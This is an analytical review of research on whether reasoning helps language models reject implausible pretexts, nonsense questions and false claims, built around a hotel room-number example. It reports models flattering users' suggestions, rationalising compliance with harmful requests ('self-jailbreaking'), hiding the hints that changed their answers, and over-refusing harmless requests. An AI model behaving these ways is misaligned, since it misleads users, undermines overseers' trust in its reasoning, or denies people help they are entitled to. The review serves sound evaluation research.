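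A person can expose a fraudster posing as their bank by hanging up and ringing the bank on its published number. Reflective people might be more likely to do this, even if they find the caller as convincing as anyone else does. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* cites research in which people with high cognitive reflection were more inclined to verify information, while those with low reflection were more gullible and more vulnerable to scams. Verification also depends on having an independent source and enough time to consult it, and a fraudster who says the money will be gone in ten minutes is trying to deny the victim both.

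## What would have to be true for the human findings to apply to language models?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train some of these models, called reasoning models, to write out a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reflective people are somewhat better at spotting implausible stories, so it is natural to expect reasoning models to see through implausible pretexts. The argument runs like this:

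1. Reflection helps people reject implausible claims.
2. Reasoning models reflect before they answer.
3. So reasoning models should reject implausible pretexts.

The conclusion needs two further assumptions. Reflection must have the same effect on a model as on a person, and a model that finds a story implausible must also refuse the request that comes with it. Suppose a hotel uses a model to answer messages, and a man who says he works for the International Hotel Police asks for a guest's room number. The model has to doubt his story and also refuse to give him the number. Research on whether people believe headlines tests only whether they doubt a claim, not whether they refuse a request that depends on it.

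### Reflective people and extra reflection

Most of the human evidence compares people with different scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) explains that a pattern across people can be the reverse of what happens when one person changes. People who work quickly on mental tests also tend to be accurate, because able people are both. But a person who speeds up makes more mistakes, so someone who knew only the comparison between people might wrongly conclude that hurrying improves accuracy.

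*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a milder mismatch in data from six samples. Comparisons between people showed only positive correlations between fear and avoidance. But the two were uncorrelated within some individuals, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

The CRT findings come from comparing high scorers with low scorers, which is like comparing two different models. They give some reason to expect that a model which does well on trick questions will also be hard to fool, but they don't show that reasoning for longer makes a model harder to fool. Experiments that hurried people are more relevant to that question, because switching reasoning on in a single model is more like giving one person extra time. These experiments show that hurry impairs judgment, but also that high CRT scorers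 keep most of their advantage under time pressure.

People who score high on tests of analytic thinking may have better intuitions. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* as an alternative to the usual view that good reasoners are better at correcting themselves. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) argue in *The smart intuitor* that cognitive capacity predicts intuitive rather than deliberate thinking. When researchers ask for a quick answer and then a considered one, many of the people whose final answer is correct gave that answer the first time.

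Language models may also be able to answer correctly without deliberate reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models problems written for the study in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). ChatGPT models solved most of them even when prevented from reasoning step by step. If a model recognises just as directly that the Hotel Police is made up, reasoning will add little.

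### What the written reasoning does

*Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study in which people thought aloud while taking a version of the CRT, defines reflection as deliberately holding back a first impulse and being aware of one's reasoning, so that one can put it into words. A model's chain of reasoning is already in words, but that doesn't show whether the model holds back a first answer or only elaborates on it.

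Reasoning is also weaker evidence of doubt in a model than in a person who checks a CRT answer unprompted. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning because developers trained it to, and it may do so as readily for an honest guest as for the Hotel Police.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of reasoning affects its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each request, each of four open models wrote five separate chains of reasoning, then five answers after each chain. If the reasoning affects whether a model refuses or complies, its answers should vary less after a single chain than across all five. They should vary just as much if the outcome was set before the reasoning began.

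Yamaguchi and colleagues found that all four models' answers varied less when the chain of reasoning was held fixed, so the written reasoning does affect what the models do. For example, suppose a model always refuses after one chain and always complies after another. On a scale from 0 (refuses) to 1 (complies fully), its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across both chains, but zero after either one.

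That does not show that the reasons in the chain led to the decision. A chain that ends "I should refuse" will naturally precede a refusal, however the model got there. Yamaguchi and colleagues took the requests for which the chain made the most difference, cut the chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there. In a model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled gradually, which looks more like deliberation than the pattern in a smaller model that had learned by imitating a larger one's reasoning. In the smaller model, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes.

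A model's answer can also be predicted from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured answer A. They looked only at cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. They trained a statistical classifier on each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. From the activations before any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the hint would change the model's answer. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of another language model that read the finished reasoning.

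Mirtaheri and Belkin call these changes of answer motivated reasoning, but an expert's opinion is evidence, and a model without any preference might reasonably follow it. The same problem arises with people, whose partisan judgments may come from expectations instead of motives. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that hints changed answers most often on common-sense questions and least often on algebra problems. This result is more relevant to pretexts, because judging a stranger's excuse is more like answering a common-sense question, with no calculation to show whether he is lying.

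Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find out why it accepted a story. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it in 54% of cases where following the hint meant agreeing with somebody, and in 36% where it meant staying consistent with an earlier answer. These percentages depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement, and Young reports that three methods of classification gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. Whichever method is used, researchers have to compare a model's answers with and without reasoning to find out whether reasoning protects it.

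### When a human finding carries over

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether reasoning affects models as it affects people, though it examined where reasoning hurts instead of where it helps. It used six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, and checked whether step-by-step reasoning also made models do worse.

In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. People do worse at this if they try to put the rules into words. When GPT-4o used reasoning, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most other models also did worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Reasoning also made models worse at recognizing faces, which are hard to describe in words, and slower to learn categories that contained exceptions to a simple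 rule.

The other three tasks gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for each.

| Task | Why thinking hurts people | Why models may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that statements contradict each other | Most have no training in logic, and explaining the statements away hides the contradiction | Their training text includes a great deal of logic |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills | It displaces a better method, imagining the movement | They have no such method to displace |
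| Choosing between options with many features | They can't keep all the features in mind | The whole list stays available to them |

Liu and colleagues had expected this division. A human result tends to carry over to models when they share its cause, and may not when the cause is specific to people, such as a short memory. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may be out of date, but the principle doesn't depend on them.

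Applying the principle to pretexts requires knowing why reflection helps people. Pennycook and Rand's explanation is that people avoid the effort of checking a story against what they know. Part of this supports the argument, because a language model has read about far more subjects than any one person and so has more to check a story against. However, it may also find some true stories implausible because they concern events after its training ended. The part about effort is harder to apply, because a model that answers at once does not do so to avoid effort and may fail for a different reason.

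### Training to help and to agree

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Young cites research in which five leading assistants consistently shifted their answers towards what the user suggested, and other research in which larger models did this more. A model that does this might give the man the room number even if the text it had processed contained ample reason to doubt him.

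Extra reasoning can help a model that accepts a pretext because it has not compared the story with what it knows, but it may not change the answer of a model that accepts the pretext because training has made it accommodating. Similarly, more thought might not have changed the response of the people at the photocopier who complied out of politeness.

Reasoning might even make an accommodating model easier to fool. If the Motivated System 2 reasoning account were applied to models, helpfulness would replace partisanship as the motive. The model would prefer to conclude that the request is fine, and one that reasons well would be better at justifying that conclusion. For example, it might suppose that the Hotel Police are a private security firm, or that the man translated his job title badly.

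There is some evidence that language models engage in motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025) use a definition from psychology: working towards a desired outcome by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, they trained models to prefer one kind of choice, then instructed them to prefer the opposite, and found that the models increasingly wrote justifications for following their training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) report that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes recognised that a request was harmful, then supplied an innocent purpose for it. They also found that a small amount of safety training largely corrected this.

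*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on tasks about what other people know and intend. The models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification. They were more often wrong when they reasoned at greater length. Hard questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning also improved results, which is better evidence that the length itself did some harm.

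The human evidence for motivated System 2 reasoning is weak, but this gives little reassurance about models. Whether a model's reasoning serves a trained preference depends on how its developers trained it, which can't be inferred from the behaviour of Democrats and Republicans. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can train copies of the same model towards opposite preferences. Howe and Carroll did this with preferences for cautious and risky choices, and the models produced justifications for the trained preference in both cases.

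A model's preferred conclusion may also be to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two methods of safety training for a small reasoning model. The original model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless requests, while the two safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. A model trained this way could reason its way to distrusting an honest person. It would rarely fall for a pretext, but only because its threshold for accepting any request would be so high.

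### What thinking can find in a story

Even a model that reasons without any preference is limited by what the story contains. The claim about the Hotel Police is implausible because it conflicts with common knowledge. If the man says instead that he is the guest's brother, his claim is plausible, but the model can't verify it from the message. Reasoning should help much more with the implausible claim.

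An invented example with numbers shows why. Suppose that 95% of the people who ask the hotel for a room number are honest and 5% are deceptive, so the odds that an asker is honest are 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing a story are

odds after the story = odds before × (share of honest askers who tell it / share of deceptive askers who tell it)

If honest and deceptive askers are equally likely to say that they are the guest's brother, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1, however long the model reasons about the claim.

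Now suppose the man says that a thief took his phone and he is writing from a stranger's, and that 1% of honest askers and 10% of deceptive ones say this. Honest askers are a tenth as likely to say it, so the odds that he is honest fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, and the probability falls from 95% to about 66%. A model that answered at once might treat the stolen phone as a harmless detail and stay at 95%, while one that considered who tends to say such things could get to 66%. Further thought should not take it below 66%, because thinking can help the model notice evidence in the story but can't add any.

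Among 10,000 people asking, 95 honest people and 50 deceptive ones would tell this story. If the model turned all of them away, it would refuse about two honest people for every deceptive one. That may be right when they ask for a room number, because giving it to a stalker does far more harm than making a brother wait in the lobby, but it would be a poor policy when they ask to check out an hour late. A model can therefore judge a story correctly and still have good reason to do what the person asks.

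Deceptive people can also change their stories. If they learn that the stolen phone arouses suspicion, they will say what honest people say, and their story will no longer be evidence of deception. Reasoning is most useful against people who choose their stories badly, such as the man who claims to be from the Hotel Police.

To separate honest askers from deceptive ones better than the story allows, the model needs new information. Suppose it sends a message to the guest's room, and the guest confirms the visit for 90% of honest askers and 5% of deceptive ones. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the man with the stolen phone is honest by 18, which raises the probability from 66% to 97%. If no confirmation comes, the probability falls to about 17%.

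Reasoning could lead a model to make such a check, but the model could also reason instead of checking. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with access to search and other tools did worse when it reasoned first. Sometimes it confidently reached a wrong answer and never used the tool it needed. In other cases, it searched for confirmation of what it already expected, or wrongly concluded that it couldn't open a document without trying to. These are examples of failure, so they don't show how often reasoning has this effect. A model at the hotel might similarly become certain about the brother through reasoning when it could have asked the guest.

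### What the rival accounts predict

Reasoning could therefore improve a model's judgment of pretexts, make the model more suspicious, make it more accommodating, or have no effect. If researchers count only how many pretexts a model accepts, they can't tell better judgment from greater suspicion. The invented figures below show how turning on reasoning could affect one model. As with headlines, *d′* measures truth sensitivity and *c* measures the acceptance threshold.

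| | Honest requests accepted | Pretexts accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| On, and it improves judgment | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| On, and it adds suspicion | 67% | 20% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| On, and it serves helpfulness | 97% | 73% | 1.3 | −1.2 |

The model accepts only 20% of the pretexts whether it has better judgment or is just more suspicious. But the more suspicious model also turns away a third of the honest people, so its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell the two apart, has not improved.

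Further tests could show why the change occurs. The next table lists the predictions of three accounts. In the first, the model uses reasoning to check the story against information it already has. In the second, it uses reasoning to justify a trained preference for helping. In the third, its answer is settled before the reasoning begins.

| Test | Reasoning checks the story | Reasoning defends helping | Answer already settled |
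|---|---|---|---|
| Switch reasoning on for implausible pretexts | Accepts fewer | Accepts as many or more | No change |
| Switch it on for pretexts that honest people use just as often | Little change | Accepts as many or more | No change |
| Ask only whether the story is true, with no request attached | Reasoning helps here too | Reasoning does less harm than when there is a request | No change |
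| Train a copy of the model to prefer refusing | Reasoning still improves judgment | Reasoning now produces more refusals, including of honest people | The copy refuses more, with or without reasoning |
| Swap in reasoning from another run that ended differently | Answer usually changes | Answer usually changes | Answer stays the same |

Each account could be right about different models, or about different requests to the same model. Reasoning might help a model see through the Hotel Police and also lead it to a charitable explanation for the stolen phone, much as people can be both lazy and biased.

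The comparison has to be between two settings of one model, because a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in their training as well, and Yong and Bach found that training on mathematics can itself make a model more compliant. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests simple operations on letters and words, made this comparison by running two recent models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made one of them worse on some tasks and made almost no difference to the other, which was already getting nearly everything right. A third model did very well with reasoning but had no setting without it, so its scores can't show that reasoning was the cause.

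The model that was already near the top of the scale had little room to improve, and tests of pretexts could have the same problem. If every false story is as crude as the Hotel Police, a good model may reject them all immediately, and reasoning will appear useless. Reasoning also can't help if every story is as ordinary as the brother's, because the model has no evidence to find. A useful test needs stories like the stolen phone, which contain some evidence that is easy to miss, and some of the people telling them should be honest.

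## Do language models doubt nonsense and false claims more when they reason?

Reasoning does not reliably make language models more doubtful of nonsense and false claims. Some models reject nonsensical questions more often with reasoning switched on, and others less often. Reasoning makes models somewhat harder to talk out of correct answers, and it barely changes how often they refuse harmful requests. Few of these tests include true claims or honest users for comparison, so when reasoning does make a model more doubtful, it is often unclear whether its judgment has improved or it has just become harder to convince.

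The cleanest comparison switches reasoning on and off in a single model, but the switch may not fully work. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests whether four models with such a switch, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, still write out inferences before answering when thinking is off. According to its subtitle, they "keep thinking when told not to". If so, some on-off comparisons compare more reasoning with less, and may understate the effect of reasoning.

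### Rating profound-sounding nonsense

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave language models the task that psychologists use to measure bullshit receptivity in people. GPT-4 and five open models rated 30 nonsense sentences from the human research, ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements on the original five-point scale. The researchers also made 60 new nonsense sentences. The models rated them much like the published ones, so the models were probably not just repeating something from their training text.

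GPT-4 apparently gave nonsense an average rating of 3.70 for profundity, compared with 2.56 from people. It overrated the quotations and the mundane statements by about as much, so it seems to have had a low threshold for calling anything profound, and it was not clearly worse than people at telling nonsense from the rest. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, which looks more like a failure to detect it. Tk-Instruct gave low ratings to everything, including the quotations, so it wasn't detecting nonsense either.

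Training may explain some of this. The developers of Llama 2 trained one of its two versions on people's ratings of its answers, and that version rated the statements as more profound than the other did. A single pair of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the concern that training a model to please people makes it too agreeable.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues tried ten prompts. In seven, they told the model to reason step by step, which had no significant effect on the ratings. In two others, they first gave the model one or three examples. After seeing the examples, GPT-4 rated nonsense at about the human level, lower than before, while its ratings of quotations and mundane statements did not clearly change. The examples therefore improved its discernment, perhaps by supplying a cue, as inoculation does for people.

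The researchers had each model give its rating as a single token, the small unit of text in which models write. The models therefore had little or no opportunity to write out any steps, whatever the prompt told them to do. The experiment is best read as a record of how 2023 models responded immediately, and it does not establish that examples help and reasoning doesn't.

A later experiment suggests that models rate such sentences partly by who is speaking. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) uses language models to repeat a study in which 10,195 people from 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. People found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the guru higher. In one format, two of the models always gave the scientist's statements the lowest rating and gave the guru's statements between 4 and 7 out of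 7.

The experiment also included new statements with the same sentence structure but physics vocabulary. They were equally meaningless, yet the guru's rating fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. The models were apparently judging whether the words suited the speaker. That check would expose a careless impostor, but not one who used the right vocabulary.

### Questions that make no sense

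Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a more recent test, with 100 questions that use real professional terms but make no sense. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of the paragraphs in a company's board resolution, but fiduciary intensity is not a legal concept. Three language models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. The website Arena reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

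The share of answers with clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best model not made by Anthropic, Claude's developer, was Qwen 3.5, at 78%, and the best from OpenAI and Google reached 48%. Using more reasoning tokens was not reliably associated with a higher score. Arena adds that extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic. It suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they are given, so these models use the extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than question the problem.

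The explanation is plausible, but Arena illustrates the decline with a chart that includes only models that got worse. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, finds more mixed results in the same data by comparing each of 25 models at different reasoning levels. Reasoning helped 8 models, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised the average score of Anthropic's models by 0.04, but lowered OpenAI's by 0.09 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's by 0.27. The average change across all 25 was about −0.01.

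Some of the individual differences could also be due to chance. According to AI Productivity, a news site, GPT-5.4 pushed back clearly on 48% of the questions with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning at its maximum, a difference of six questions.

Ashita Orbis argues that even the declines result mostly from the scoring. The graders have to judge whether the answer outweighs the pushback, so longer answers tend to lose points. Reasoning made Claude models' answers 47 characters shorter on average and the other models' answers 155 characters longer. The more an answer grew, the more its score tended to fall (a correlation of −0.38).

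That correlation would account for only about 14% of the variation in how scores changed. The causation may also run the other way, because a model that takes a nonsensical question seriously has more to write. In one of the critique's examples, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning bluntly rejected the premise of a legal question. With reasoning, it called it "a magnificent question" and built an answer from several theories. Ashita Orbis thinks the second answer shows a deeper understanding that the graders failed to reward. It seems more likely that the model reasoned its way into accepting nonsense, which is what Arena says happens.

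The critique is more convincing when it distinguishes noticing nonsense from refusing to go along with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system on it. All three graders gave this answer the lowest score. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the user, who will probably use a scoring system if given one. But the model did notice that the term was invented, so the score measures its behavior rather than what it detected. An automatic search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in about 6% of the lowest-scoring answers. The share that involved doubt could be higher, since a model can express doubt in other words or doubt a question without writing that it does.

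The choice of model matters much more than whether it reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, scored 91%. Arena thinks specific training choices are responsible, because neither size nor reasoning explains the pattern. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 but scored only 13%. These results cover models up to early 2026, so we can infer little from them about how newer ones would do.

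### Training in reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 sets of questions that a model should decline to answer as asked, because the answer is unknown, essential information is missing, or the premise is false. Across 20 models, training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where such training should help most. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

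The figure compares models with and without the training, so it doesn't show that a model would abstain more if its user turned reasoning off. It also covers several kinds of unanswerable question. Inventing a missing detail and accepting a false premise both count as failures to abstain, but only the second is a failure to doubt a false claim.

### Valid questions as controls

All the questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. A fair test also needs sensible questions, to check whether the model wrongly rejects those too.

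*RPCBench* (2026) tests how models handle faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations, and also checks whether they wrongly object to valid requests. It has 400 pairs of requests, identical except that one request in each pair contains a false or otherwise defective premise. Eleven models together gave 4,400 responses to each kind of request. They spotted 49.45% of the faulty premises and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the valid requests.

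If we count a request as accepted when the model doesn't object, these models accepted 99.45% of the valid requests and 50.55% of the faulty ones, so they were clearly not suspicious of everything. By the formulas used for headlines, that is a truth sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.5 and an acceptance threshold of about −1.3. The sensitivity is about twice the average for people judging headlines, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The models' main weakness here appears to be that their threshold is far too low. With the same sensitivity and a threshold of 0, they would object to about 90% of the faulty requests and about 10% of the valid ones.

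That calculation assumes that the faulty premises are all about equally hard to spot. If half of them are obvious and the other half undetectable, a stricter threshold would add false alarms and catch nothing more. A company whose customers nearly always make valid requests might also prefer a more lenient threshold. Still, given this result, a model that became more suspicious when it reasoned might do better on a test like this even if its sensitivity didn't improve. RPCBench's control experiment doesn't compare reasoning settings, so it cannot show whether that happens.

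The controls also have to resemble the items they are compared with. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) makes this point about tests in which a model has to find errors of reasoning. These tests include items without fallacies, but many of them are off-topic remarks, bare opinions or fragments. Two annotators searched 183 of the fallacy-free items for valid arguments of the same type as a fallacy in the test and found three.

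If the fallacy is an appeal to an irrelevant authority, such as an actor recommending a heart drug, the proper control is a cardiologist recommending it. If the only other items are remarks about the weather, a model can get full marks by objecting whenever anyone cites an authority. The study therefore pairs eight types of fallacy with valid arguments of the same form. It concludes that existing tests reward models for recognising a type of argument rather than for telling good arguments from bad ones.

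### Talking a model out of a correct answer

The best evidence that reasoning protects models comes from studies of persuasion. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to change one another's answers. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) could run with reasoning on or off, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without it. On the factual questions, they counted only cases in which the model had first answered correctly and another model then argued for a particular wrong answer.

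The three models adopted the wrong answer less often with reasoning on. The rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its written reasoning. However, sending that reasoning made persuaders more successful by an average of 21 points, about twice the 10.4-point reduction.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text, to find out why it was so effective.

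| Sent along with the argument | How often the other model gave in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better, much like the empty reasons in the photocopier study. Content still mattered to some extent. Reasoning that didn't fit the argument (last row) made models less likely to give in than no reasoning at all, so they must have detected that something was wrong.

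Reasoning does help models resist persuasion, but it may not improve their judgment. Zhao and colleagues started only from correct answers, so changing to the persuader's answer was always a mistake, and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. To find out whether reasoning improves judgment, they would also have to start from wrong answers and have the persuader argue for the right one. If reasoning also made models keep their wrong answers, it would only have made them harder to persuade. They also put the correct answer at option A and the persuader's at option D in every question, so any change in a model's preference for one position would affect the results.

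In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested longer attempts at persuasion. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then sent up to four messages to persuade them of the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again separately and required a bare yes or no. This is a better measure of what a model will assert than its reply to the persuader, because a model can reject an argument in that reply and still change its answer.

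The table shows how often each model kept a correct answer when a persuader argued against it, averaged over the three subjects. The last column covers messages with a note giving the persuader a supervisor's role.

| | No claim of authority | Persuader is a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 12.6% |
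| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The models differed greatly, and size does not explain the differences, since the smaller Qwen model kept to the right answer more often than the larger one. The six models did worst on medical questions, keeping to the right answer on an average of only 18% of them, compared with 44% of general knowledge questions. GPT-4o-mini's lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used only questions that GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, had answered with at least 95% confidence.

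None of the six is a reasoning model, so the study did not test whether reasoning helps. It did test a simpler kind of self-examination, having the model state its confidence. Huang and colleagues expected this to make models more resistant, but the models gave in sooner. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because asking for a confidence score doesn't make a model check anything. It does suggest that prompting a model to reflect on its certainty is not a safe substitute for giving it something to check.

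Training helped some models a great deal. After Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on persuasion attempts that had worked, it resisted persuasion 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the persuader always argued for the wrong answer, so a model could score well by learning to ignore all persuasion.

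### When every statement is true

Checking a claim against what one knows helps little when each part is true and only the connection between them is false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,090 rumours that had circulated on Twitter during six news events. For each rumour, they arranged truthful material into posts that suggested it without stating it as fact, then asked 14 models whether the posts supported the rumour.

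In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing in the posts established the order of the deaths. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, often after reporting high confidence in their reading of the posts. Hu and colleagues report that the pattern persisted with different reasoning prompts.

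We would expect reasoning to make this error worse, or at least not to fix it. The model infers a story that connects the posts, and more reasoning could easily produce such an inference. A model that accepts a rumour the posts do not establish has misjudged the evidence, even if the rumour is true.

A more specific check did help. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, ignoring anything the reader would have to assume, and passes its verdict to the model. They tested it in four models on both rumours and non-rumours, and accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Because the test included both kinds of claim, the gain can't come from doubting everything.

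For *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 claims, all false, at four levels of plausibility from highly plausible to impossible. They introduced the claims into simulated communities of agents, which are language models that can act on their own. These agents exchanged messages, searched a small web and published articles, and some were told to promote a claim. Up to 96% of the others came to accept it, and acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped.

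How far a claim spread depended partly on its plausibility, as Pennycook and Rand's account of headlines would predict. But these agents also saw articles supporting the claim, and it is not obviously unreasonable to accept a surprising claim after finding several articles in favour of it. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings, though they did not remove the false beliefs. The most effective measures cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. The set included no true claims, so we can't tell how many of those the corrected agents would also have rejected.

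Yu and colleagues wanted to know how false claims spread, not whether reasoning stops them, but their four levels would suit a test of whether reasoning helps mainly with implausible claims.

### Claims about who is speaking

To judge a pretext, a model has to assess a claim about the user that it usually can't look up. The supervisor condition in Huang and colleagues' experiment is a simple example, since it adds only a note about the persuader's role. That role had no bearing on whether the answer to a question about medical research was yes or no.

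Presenting the persuader as a supervisor affected most of the models. Llama 3.3-70B became easier to mislead (its score fell from 21.7% to 12.6%), and GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models became slightly easier to mislead, but Mistral 7B resisted twice as often. An average across models would hide these differences. Credentials apparently don't affect all language models the same way, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

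The models also responded to the stated roles of scientist and guru, and how they responded depended on whether the role suited what the speaker said. Neither experiment shows whether a model would disclose something it should withhold, such as a guest's room number, to a person with the right title.

### Refusing with and without reasoning

Experiments on refusal measure what a model does, and their evidence about reasoning seems contradictory at first. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing a model's chain of reasoning made its answers vary less. The answers of OpenAI's open model then hardly varied at all (an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1). But the models refused some requests every time, whatever reasoning they had written beforehand.

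If reasoning has that much influence, switching it off should change how models respond. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 harmful requests on 16 model configurations, including four models run both with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each of the four replied without doing what the user asked.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% |
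| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The largest change is 1.5 percentage points, or three requests out of 200. Three of the models complied slightly more often with reasoning on, and one complied slightly less often. The grading was imperfect, since a model classified whether each reply had complied, and its labels differed from those of human annotators on 5 of 100 test cases.

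The two results are compatible, because a total can stay the same while many individual outcomes change. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. It refused 136 of Li and colleagues' requests when it didn't reason and 134 when it did. Reasoning may have changed only two outcomes, or it may have turned 20 refusals into compliance and 18 cases of compliance into refusals. Some changes in both directions are likely, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that for some requests one chain of reasoning led to refusal and another to compliance.

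Li and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish these possibilities without a count of how many individual requests had different results at the two settings. That count would also show how precise the totals are. If one request in ten changed, for example, the margin of error on each model's difference would be about ±4 points, so reasoning could have a modest effect that this test would miss. The researchers would also need to send each request several times at both settings to separate the effect of reasoning from ordinary variation between answers.

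Reasoning changed how some models explained their refusals. The share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and more of its refusals cited ethics. For GPT-5.3, the share without a reason rose from 9.1% to 14.7%. A better explanation is useful, but it doesn't mean the model judged the request better.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model detect a false excuse. Many of the requests were openly harmful, so there was often no excuse to doubt, and a model may recognise that such a request is harmful without reasoning. That can't fully explain the results for the Qwen models, which fully complied with about a quarter to a third of the requests at either setting, so they could have refused many more. They may have recognised the harm and complied anyway, or not seen those requests as harmful.

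Li and colleagues mention separate research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Such a model refuses regardless of the user's reasons, so it would turn away someone with a good reason as well as someone with a pretext.

### Honest users as controls

Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their test has the same limitation as one with only nonsense questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues included borderline requests, but they studied where in the reasoning a refusal forms, not whether models treat honest and dishonest people differently. Neither study systematically varied who the user claimed to be.

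The paired design of RPCBench would adapt well to pretexts. Each pair would contain the same request and stated purpose, but in one version a detail elsewhere in the conversation would conflict with that purpose. For instance, two people might each say they are collecting a parcel for a neighbour who is away, but an earlier message in the second person's conversation shows that the neighbour is at home. A model with good judgment should help the first person and question the second, while a merely suspicious model would question both.

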